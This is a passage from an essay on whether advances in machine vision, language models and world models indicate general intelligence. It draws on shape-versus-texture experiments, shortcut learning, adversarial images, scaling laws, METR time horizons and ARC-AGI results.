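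Original discoveries by LLMs are harder for the theory to explain. Collins and Thorne allow that computers can do original work in what they call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely on their methods that progress takes time and resources but no creativity. They might count mathematics as hypernormal, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. But mathematicians had the same standards during the decades when they failed to prove theorems that LLMs have now proved, so it is hard to argue that finding those proofs required no creativity.

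One of Collins's two answers to the general charge, given in 2021, puts the responsibility on AI researchers. Physicists, he wrote, define their aim exactly and are the first to point out what they have not achieved. If AI researchers did the same, he argued, critics would not have to keep reminding them. This is good advice, but critics still need to say in advance what would count as success.

Collins gave his second answer in 2024, after an anonymous referee had called his paper on LLMs out of date before it was published. A newer version of ChatGPT had not repeated the errors about his books. Collins replied that the change might be due to chance, or to a patch that checked titles against a list. If the developers had found a deeper solution, he wanted to know how it worked, because that would teach everyone something about socialisation. He admitted that he was not up to date with the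 technology and wished he understood the transformer, the type of network behind LLMs. But he thought that outsiders who understood human knowledge should act as a "red team", a group that looks for weaknesses in another team's work. He wrote that it is useful for this purpose to argue that the builders will "never" manage one thing without first doing another, and that if the critics are wrong, everyone will have learned something.

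Collins's model of a critic is Hubert Dreyfus, who predicted that no computer would beat a chess grandmaster. The prediction failed, but Collins thinks it helped people see that the winning machines did not play as people do. This is a reasonable defence of criticism, but it also gives less reason to trust critics' predictions, because a red team can do its job well even if most of its objections fail. Collins writes that machines will never understand society without a proper socialisation, but his own account of the critic's role suggests treating this as a challenge to the builders rather than a forecast.

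## Whether vision systems see as people do

The networks that won the ImageNet contest may have learned what objects look like in general, or they may have relied on shortcuts that work only for the contest's kind of photograph. If they relied on shortcuts, their scores are poor evidence of how they would handle other pictures, let alone of wider intelligence. Researchers tested this by changing pictures so that a likely shortcut no longer led to the right answer. The best-known of these experiments date from 2013 to 2020 and tested networks that are now obsolete, but the experiments are still the best guide to what the early scores measured.

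### A cat with an elephant's skin

A network could label a photograph of a cat by the cat's outline or by the texture of its fur. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another. Their 1,280 test images included a cat covered in elephant skin. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds, then a burst of visual noise to limit further processing, and chose one of 16 categories, such as cat, elephant or bicycle. Four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet classified the same images.

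When an answer matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet did so 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. AlexNet was the least accurate of the four on ImageNet but the closest to people on this measure. Four networks are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits the suspicion that some of the later gains in accuracy came from better use of texture.

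A cat with elephant skin has no correct label, and the experimenters told participants so, which means these figures measure a preference rather than mistakes. On images that did have a correct label, the networks recognised nearly all the objects in colour and greyscale photographs but did much worse than people on silhouettes and outlines of the same objects. The networks had trained only on photographs, so the unfamiliar style may explain part of their difficulty.

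Networks probably came to rely on texture because it was enough to do well in the ImageNet contest. Two of the co-authors, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge, had built networks that examined a picture only in small squares, without relating distant parts to one another. Such a network can detect fur or part of a wheel, but not the outline of a whole animal. With squares 33 pixels wide, its top-5 error on ImageNet was 13.6%, lower than the 16.4% with which AlexNet won in 2012, so a program could have won that year without recognising the overall shape of anything. Even with squares 9 pixels wide, one of its five guesses was right for 70% of the pictures.

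Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer identified the object, and trained ResNet-50 on the results. The network now chose the shape 81% of the time. Its design was the same as before, so the difference came from the data. It also did better on unfamiliar pictures, with a top-5 accuracy of 82.6% on ordinary photographs despite having trained on none. The network trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on the repainted ones. A version trained on both kinds of picture, and then again on the ordinary ones, slightly outperformed the original on ImageNet and raised the score on a separate test of locating objects from 70.7 to 75.1.

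Skin texture is a real feature of elephants, so a network that relies on it to recognize them has learned something true about them. But training on ImageNet did little to make the network learn their shape as well.

### Odd angles and altered pixels

In most photographs on the web, chairs stand upright and frying pans are in kitchens. In 2019, Andrei Barbu and colleagues paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes at unusual angles and in unusual places, such as a chair on its back or a hammer on a bed. Their collection, ObjectNet, has 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. Networks of the time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Ali Borji later recovered some of this loss by cropping each picture to the labelled object, so clutter accounted for part of the loss. The rest is consistent with Yuille and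 Liu's argument that no collection of pictures can cover every combination of object, angle and setting.

Networks can also fail on pictures that look normal to a person. Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered this in 2013. They kept a network's weights fixed and used backpropagation to calculate how to change each pixel to increase the error. In the best-known example, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a year later, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice, it labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

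Comparing networks with people on these adversarial images is not entirely fair, because the images are designed using a calculation that nobody can run on a human brain. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that images designed to fool several networks at once also influenced people who saw them for a fraction of a second, though far less than they influenced the networks.

A 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues helps explain what goes wrong. They altered pictures so that a network would mistake a dog for a cat, for example, labelled them with the mistaken answer, and trained a new network only on these pictures. To a person, the training set looked mislabelled, yet the new network did fairly well on normal pictures with correct labels. The invisible patterns must therefore carry real information about dogs and cats that networks pick up and people miss. On this account,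 adversarial images fool networks for the same reason the elephant-skinned cat does. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person would use it.

### Shortcut learning

In 2020, Robert Geirhos and colleagues grouped such failures under the name shortcut learning. In one of their examples, rats seemed to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls, despite having poor colour vision, but they were actually smelling the paint. Similarly, a network that appeared to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, using details such as a metal marker that technicians placed in the picture. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so this worked until the network was given scans from a new hospital.

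The usual test cannot reveal a shortcut, because the training and test pictures are random samples from the same collection. If fur or a metal marker goes with the right answer in the training pictures, it does so in the test pictures too. The paper therefore recommends out-of-distribution tests, such as ObjectNet, whose pictures differ systematically from the training data.

The rats also show that shortcut learning occurs outside deep learning. Any learner may settle on the easiest cue that works, and what it learns depends on whether that cue ever fails in its experience. This is a reason not to take ImageNet scores at face value, but it also suggests more varied data as a remedy.

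### What larger models and more data changed

The remedy has largely worked. OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web. One version of it labels 76.2% of ImageNet pictures correctly with a single guess, the same share as an older network, ResNet-101. On ObjectNet, whose pictures were taken under other conditions, CLIP scores 72.3% and ResNet-101 scores 32.6%. On sketches of ImageNet objects, CLIP scores 60.2% and ResNet-101 scores 25.2%. CLIP had not trained on ImageNet's own training set, so it had less opportunity to learn that collection's peculiarities.

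Vision networks' preference for shape over texture also increased. In 2023, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues at Google reported that a network with 22 billion weights chose the shape 87% of the time when an image's shape and texture conflicted. Most earlier networks chose it 20% to 30% of the time, and people about 96%.

The web contains many sketches and badly framed photographs, so test pictures of these kinds may be familiar to a network trained on much of it. To check this, Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed the training pictures most similar to the test pictures and retrained CLIP in 2023. Accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall, so close matches in the training data explain only part of the improvement.

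Accurate networks do not necessarily make the same mistakes as people. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos et al., 2021) compared networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, such as silhouettes and images with added noise. The best networks, mostly those with the largest training sets, matched or beat people on most of the sets, but they tended to get different pictures wrong. The mistakes of networks with quite different designs overlapped much more with one another than with people's mistakes, although more training data often narrowed this gap too. GoogLeNet and a human annotator had also tended to make different mistakes on ImageNet.

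### The dispute over models of the brain

Neuroscientists use neural networks as models of the visual system, so it matters to them whether networks see as people do. A common test is to show the same pictures to an animal and to a network, fit a formula that predicts the activity of the animal's neurons from the activity of the network's units, and check the formula on new pictures. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that the better a network was at recognising objects, the better it predicted the activity of neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys' brains. This encouraged the hope that engineers would understand biological vision simply by building better recognisers.

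In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued that a network's success in predicting brain activity proves little about whether it works as the brain does. A network that relies on texture can predict the activity of a brain that relies on shape, because texture and shape go together in ordinary photographs. Things with elephant skin, for example, are nearly always shaped like elephants. Bowers and colleagues wanted experiments that vary one factor at a time, and pointed out that networks fail to reproduce many findings from such experiments in psychology.

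The replies accepted much of the criticism. *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice* (2023) agrees that a successful model must explain and predict the results of hypothesis-driven experiments as well as observational data. It objects mainly to the pessimism, because networks change quickly and a present limit may soon disappear. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) calls them promising but not yet adequate. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data and learning algorithms* (2023) goes further than Bowers in one respect: it argues that the mismatch with human vision is growing as networks become larger and more accurate. It attributes this to training methods, which can change.

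By 2025 the early hope that more accurate networks would also see more like people looked doubtful. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) reports that the match between networks and primate vision levelled off, and in some cases got worse, as the networks' accuracy approached or passed the human level. Bowers seems to have been right that a system can recognise objects well without recognising them as people do.

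The most accurate vision networks seem to be becoming less like the visual cortex. This matters less for general intelligence than for neuroscience, since a machine could be intelligent without resembling a brain. But it weakens the argument from a common cortical algorithm, which depends on networks working like the visual cortex.

### Counting crossings and following lines

In a typical LLM that accepts pictures, a network called a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, which the language model processes together with the question. This creates a new kind of shortcut, because the model may be able to answer a question about a picture from the words alone. In MMMU, a widely used test of college-level questions with pictures, 42.9% of the questions turned out not to need the picture.

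*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of sight designed so that general knowledge would not help. The researchers showed four leading models simple shapes and asked questions such as whether two circles overlap, how many times two lines cross, which letter of a word is circled, and how many coloured routes connect two stations on a small map. The models averaged 58.07% across the seven tasks. Guessing would score about 24%, and the researchers expected people to score 100%. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.84%. Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance at counting overlapping circles like those in the Olympic logo.

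The models could read the word and identify a ring, but struggled when the ring was on the word. When the researchers moved the letters or shapes further apart, most models improved, and some reached nearly 100% accuracy. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others, which suggests that insufficient reasoning was not the problem.

To find where the information was lost, the researchers also trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to answer from the output of two small open models' vision encoders. It was right at least 99.47% of the time on the overlapping circles and the crossing lines, so the encoders had captured the necessary information but the language models hadn't used it. The probe had the advantage of being trained on these exact tasks, and the experiment covered only two models and two tasks. Still, the result suggests that "blind" is the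 wrong word, because at least some of these failures arose after the picture had been encoded.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) builds a harder test from exercises for children. Its 388 questions involve following tangled lines, finding matching figures, counting stacked blocks or imagining folded paper. Sixteen adults averaged 94.1%. In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 14.2%. Adults made no mistakes when counting blocks, some of which were hidden behind others, while the best model was right 20.5% of the time.

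The study also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The comparison attracted attention, but it used few questions, and all the children came from one school.

Chen and colleagues attribute the models' errors to their reliance on language. In one puzzle, three crossing lines connect pieces of rubbish to coloured bins. A person follows one line by eye, while Gemini described the route in words ("curves down", "runs along the bottom") and switched to the wrong line at a crossing. The researchers also tested models that can draw their answers, which should do much better if words were the whole problem. On 280 adapted questions, the best image generator got 18.3% right and solved no mazes. The two tests use different questions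 and marking, so the scores are not directly comparable, but drawing clearly did not remove the difficulty.

### How quickly the scores rose

These results were out of date within months. The table accompanying Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives BabyVision scores from about July 2026 for models that could write and run Python programs while answering. In August, Alibaba reported results for its Qwen models with and without such programs.

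| | Without running code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94.1% | |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (January 2026) | 49.7% | |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | |
| Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026) | 65.7% | 85.6% |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | | 88.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | | 90.5% |

Alibaba Cloud reported that an intermediate model, Qwen3.5, scored 43.3% or 52.3% depending on the set-up. Both 27B models in the table have 27 billion weights, so size cannot explain why the later one scores more than twice as high without code. Better training is the more likely reason. This fits the linear probe evidence, because a model whose encoder already holds the information may only need training to use it.

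Running code adds another 20 points for Qwen3.8-27B. A program can enlarge part of a picture, compare two figures pixel by pixel or trace a line through a crossing. This is similar to using a finger or a ruler, though it differs from how a child solves a maze by eye. For most purposes, the answer matters more than how the model reached it. But scores above 85% measure seeing combined with programming, while the adults worked from the pictures alone.

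Scores on well-known tests also call for caution, because developers can train on similar puzzles. Chen and colleagues had collected 1,400 training examples of this kind. Scores on newer or harder tests were lower. On PerceptionBench, Moonshot's own test of elementary visual skills, the best result in the July table was 59.7%. On ZeroBench, a set of very difficult questions about pictures, the best models solved 23% without tools and 46% with them, given five attempts at each question.

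Scores on visual tests are still rising. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026, reports a score of 73.4% on Chartography, a test of reading charts without tools, up from 44.8% for Fable 5.1. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 72.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0%. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the failures of 2024 or January 2026 as limits of current models.

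### What a perception score predicts

The claim about tasks requires more than steady improvement in perception. If a higher score is itself a step towards general intelligence, systems that see better should tend to be more capable in other ways. Qwen's results include a counterexample, a system that was much worse at visual tasks such as following a line but did better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Without code, Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 12.6% on BabyVision, while Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7%. Yet Opus scored 40.0% to Qwen's 30.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many fields, and did slightly better on a test of scientific reasoning.

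Within one family of models, perception and other abilities often improve together. Fable 5.2 beats Fable 5.1 at reading charts, at coding and on Humanity's Last Exam. But developers change many things between versions, so a common cause such as better training could account for all the gains. That would support the claim about method, but perception would not be the source of the other improvements.

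The early scores are even weaker evidence for the claim about tasks. ImageNet accuracy could rise without networks learning anything about shape, and two networks with equal ImageNet accuracy could differ enormously on ObjectNet. The later progress on unusual pictures is harder to dismiss, because coping with unfamiliar conditions is part of what people mean by general intelligence. But that progress is in recognising familiar objects from unfamiliar views, such as a chair lying on its back. The tests don't require a network to work out what to do with the chair.

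## Whether the method carried over from vision to language and reasoning

Large language models are the main test of the claim that the method carried over from vision. Their developers kept much of what had worked for vision and added several things that no ImageNet winner had.

### What language models took over from vision

The basic recipe is still to train a large network on a large collection of data, using graphics processors for the arithmetic. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's LLMs. They trained the larger version for three and a half days on eight graphics processors, while AlexNet had used two processors. By 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, nearly 3,000 times as many as AlexNet.

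LLMs also rely on a technique that vision researchers invented to train deeper networks. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that an ordinary network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on the training images, because training failed to find good weights for the extra layers. They solved this with residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, so a block that receives x and computes f(x) passes on x + f(x). If no change to x would help, the block can learn to make f(x) zero and pass on x unchanged. The additions also give backpropagation a direct path to the lower layers. Their network, ResNet, had 152 layers and won the 2015 ImageNet contest. Transformers use residual connections throughout, including GPT-3, which has 96 layers.

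Pretraining also carried over from vision to language. Vision researchers had long trained networks on ImageNet before adapting them to tasks with fewer images, such as reading medical scans. In 2018 Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder did the same with text, training a network to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles before training it to sort documents into categories. With 100 labelled examples, it did as well as a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many.

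### How steady the gains are

The most important thing to carry over was the scaling law, a smooth curve along which a network's error falls as the amount of training data grows. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu found such curves in translation, text prediction, image recognition and speech recognition. Three years later Tom Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI found similar curves for transformers that learned to generate pictures, videos and answers to mathematics problems.

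The best-known version for text comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), for which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 networks. If N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text, their formula is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/D<sup>0.28</sup>

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. No network can get the loss below the constant 1.69, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write. The other two terms are the loss added by having too few weights and too little text.

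DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens of text. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a similar amount could train a network a quarter of the size on nearly five times as much text.

| | Weights | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Predicted loss |
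|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

The formula predicts that the smaller network will perform better. DeepMind built this network, Chinchilla, and it correctly answered 67.5% of the questions in a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 60% for Gopher. The last line of the table shows that halving the two penalties takes a hundred times as much computing. This raises the typical probability of the right token only from about 14.4% to 16.3%, with a ceiling of 18.5%.

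Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI later reanalysed the data and got somewhat different constants, so the exact figures matter less than the shape of the curve. The formula also covers only prediction, so it can't be used to work out whether a network with a loss of 1.81 can do long division. The formula gave companies a good reason to spend more on training, but they had to test the better predictors to find out what they could do.

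### What developers had to add

The transformer came from work on translation. Its central mechanism, attention, weights earlier words by how much they matter to the current one. In the sentence "The cat left the mat because it was bored", the network compares "it" with the words before it and gives each a score. Suppose "cat" scores 3 and "mat" scores 1, and ignore the other words. The network raises the number e to each score, which gives 20.1 and 2.7, and converts these to shares of 88% and 12%. It then mixes numbers computed from "cat" and "mat" in those proportions and adds the result to the numbers that represent "it". Backpropagation trains the weights that produce the scores, so programmers don't have to write rules about pronouns. Attention can link any two words in a long text, whereas a convolutional layer combines only neighbouring parts of its input.

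In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google brought the transformer from language to vision by cutting pictures into small squares and treating the squares like words. When trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, the transformer did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size, but with 300 million pictures it did better. So convolution's assumptions about images, which had helped AlexNet a great deal, helped less once data were plentiful. This is what we would expect from Richard Sutton's bitter lesson, and it means one design now works for both pictures and text.

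Training networks to predict text removed the need for labels and also exposed them to written reasoning. The label "dog" on a photograph records only a conclusion, whereas a textbook often sets out the steps by which someone reached one. A network that learns to predict the book has to learn something about which steps follow from which.

The last addition is reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check. Developers give a model a large set of problems, in mathematics for instance, and have it attempt each one many times. A program compares the final answers with the correct ones. Training then adjusts the weights to make the reasoning in successful attempts more likely and that in failed ones less likely. No one has to write out a good solution for the model to imitate. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this procedure had raised one model's score from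 15.6% to 71.0% on problems from a difficult American school contest. The model had also learned to reason at greater length, because longer attempts succeeded more often.

This largely solved the problem of training the long chains of steps that slow thought requires, but only for some subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautions that it may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

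### Theorems and tasks that take days

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and says that the zeros of the zeta function that govern how the prime numbers are distributed all lie on a single line. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

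Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of computing a single number from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both formulas have many more terms for larger tables, but shortcuts keep the determinant manageable to compute. The theorem establishes that no such shortcut exists for the permanent. Researchers had tried to prove this since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions that the proof checker Lean can check.

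It is hard to know how far a single achievement, such as a proof, generalises. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures ability across many tasks by how long those tasks take people. It pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do the tasks and times them. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the task takes people. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%.

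METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon indicates the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model takes. Models usually complete such tasks several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success can also be above or below 50% on a particular two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

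*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025), in which METR introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days for a person, on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

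The figure of 27 hours is much less certain than the trend. In March 2026 METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks then in use were long enough to test it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human timings and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, an error as large as the usual difference in speed between two people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Some doublings are also harder than others. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours.

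The tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have answers that a program can score. The November update included some tasks that a program cannot score, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports weaker results on these. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving on these tasks too, since METR rates newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below" it a year earlier.

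Figures from inside the companies show a similar gap. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a horizon of a few hours on such work, far below 27 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's chart exceed OpenAI's internal figures by a factor of 33 and Google's by 41. He compares real use with extrapolations rather than METR's measurements, so these factors probably overstate the error in the measurements. They are still a good reason not to assume that a model can do every 27-hour job.

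Hardly any of this required sight, since Lean proofs and computer programs are text. Developers added image input to their models along the way, but at the beginning of 2026 the best models were still worse than six-year-olds at following tangled lines. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found a similar gap in mid-2025. Models had time horizons of an hour or more on many tests of programming and reasoning, but only about two minutes on tests of operating a computer through its screen. Poor tools may partly explain that gap, and models have improved a great deal since, but text-based abilities clearly came first.

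### Learning from video

Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li expect the senses to provide a better foundation than text, so networks that learn from video are a more direct test of whether seeing leads to thinking. Google DeepMind's Veo 3 generates short films from a written description and an optional opening picture, which lets a user set it a visual puzzle. If the picture shows a maze and the description asks for a red dot to travel to the exit, the film shows the dot either following a valid route or going through a wall.

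*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) describes how a DeepMind team, including Robert Geirhos from the elephant-skinned cat experiment, tested Veo 3 on 62 visual tasks that no one had trained it to do. The tasks ranged from finding the edges of objects to completing symmetrical patterns, and the team generated 12 videos for each. Each eight-second video has 192 frames, so the model can work towards a solution in small steps, much as an LLM does when it writes out its reasoning. Given ten attempts at each small maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of them at least once, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2.

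This kind of score is generous, because someone still has to pick the correct video out of the ten. The team also acknowledges that an LLM rewrites the user's description before the video model receives it, and that for some tasks the solution probably came from the LLM. However, the team found that an LLM working alone from the picture, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not reliably solve several of the key tasks, so the video model must have contributed something.

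A second group tested Veo 3 in 12 categories of reasoning and judged it less favorably. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) reports that the model could often find an object and keep its appearance consistent, but failed when the object was small, partly hidden or surrounded by clutter. The model did well over short stretches but worse at long chains of cause and effect, strict geometry and abstract logic. The paper concludes that video models are not yet reliable reasoners on their own but could be useful alongside models that reason in words.

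The results from Veo 3 are still some of the best evidence that training a model to predict video, like training one to predict text, produces skills that nobody trained it for. So far, though, these are skills such as finding a path or moving an object, where a person can see the solution, and they are far from the abstract reasoning in a proof.

LeCun objects to generating every pixel because much of a scene, such as the movement of leaves in the wind, is unpredictable and unimportant. V-JEPA 2, which he helped develop at Meta, learns from video without generating pixels. One network turns a video with some parts hidden into lists of numbers, and another predicts the lists for the hidden parts. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of internet video. It then correctly identified 77.3% of the actions in a test using clips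 of people handling objects, where the movement matters more than the objects.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes how the model's developers then turned it into a controller for a robot arm. They trained it on 62 hours of robot recordings to predict how an action changes the scene. To plan, it predicts the results of many possible sequences of movements and chooses the one that should end closest to a picture of the goal. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place in 65% to 80% of attempts. For longer tasks, a person had to supply pictures of intermediate goals.

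This is real planning, learned mainly from video, and few LLMs could control the arm directly. But V-JEPA 2 was trained on over 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has spent seeing the world, by LeCun's count, and it learned far less than the child. Part of the difference may be that a child can act on what it sees, whereas nearly all of V-JEPA 2's training was passive.

In September 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented Dreamer 4, an agent whose world model learned to predict the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing. The agent practised inside the model's predictions and then found diamonds in the real game, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, though it rarely succeeded. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced a month earlier, generates simulated places that a user can walk around in for a few minutes. World models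 are therefore getting better at predicting a physical scene and acting in it, as LeCun and Li want, but none can handle nearly as wide a range of tasks as LLMs.

### Puzzles made to measure learning

Mathematics and programming both have enormous literatures, so success there doesn't show how well a model handles new kinds of problems. In 2019 François Chollet designed a visual test of this ability, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns one grid into the other, for example by filling in each closed outline or sliding each shape until it hits a wall. The solver must work out the rule from these examples and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count, and each has its own rule.

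The first version of ARC remained difficult for several years. During 2024 the best score on its private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5%, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024*. The second version, released in 2025, has rules that combine in more complicated ways. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that o3 scored 53.0% on the first version but 3.0% on the second, too low to distinguish from luck. By the end of that year, the winner of the annual contest had scored 24.03% on the second version, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

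The third version, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the games were meant to test exploration, planning and memory, which a still picture cannot test. Solving a level is not enough for full marks, because the scoring method in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares the number of actions the player takes, including those used to find out the rules, with a human baseline.

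The September results in the table are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December results are from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Icecuber, contest winner | 17.0% |
| | December 2024 | Best contest entry | 55.5% |
| | May 2025 | o3 | 53.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0% |
| | Late 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | 24.03% |
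| | December 2026 | Fields Model, contest winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with its reasoning kept |
| | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |
| | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, or 100% with its reasoning kept |

The model's two scores differ because of how much it can remember. In the standard set-up, it keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had proved a long-standing conjecture about networks of points and lines but did badly at these simple games. Its score tripled once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories, so much of its apparent inability to learn was forgetting. A person playing the game does not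 lose their train of thought after every move, so the higher scores seem the fairer comparison. In the set-up that keeps earlier reasoning, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

The best systems mostly solve ARC-AGI, a visual test of general intelligence, as a programming problem, using methods that came from language and code. LLMs usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour, so the task requires little perception. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. It writes a program to turn the first grid of each example pair into the second, runs it on the examples, and revises it. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, it tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. GPT-6 Astra did something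 similar without the special design, and created its own shorthand for the rules of each game.

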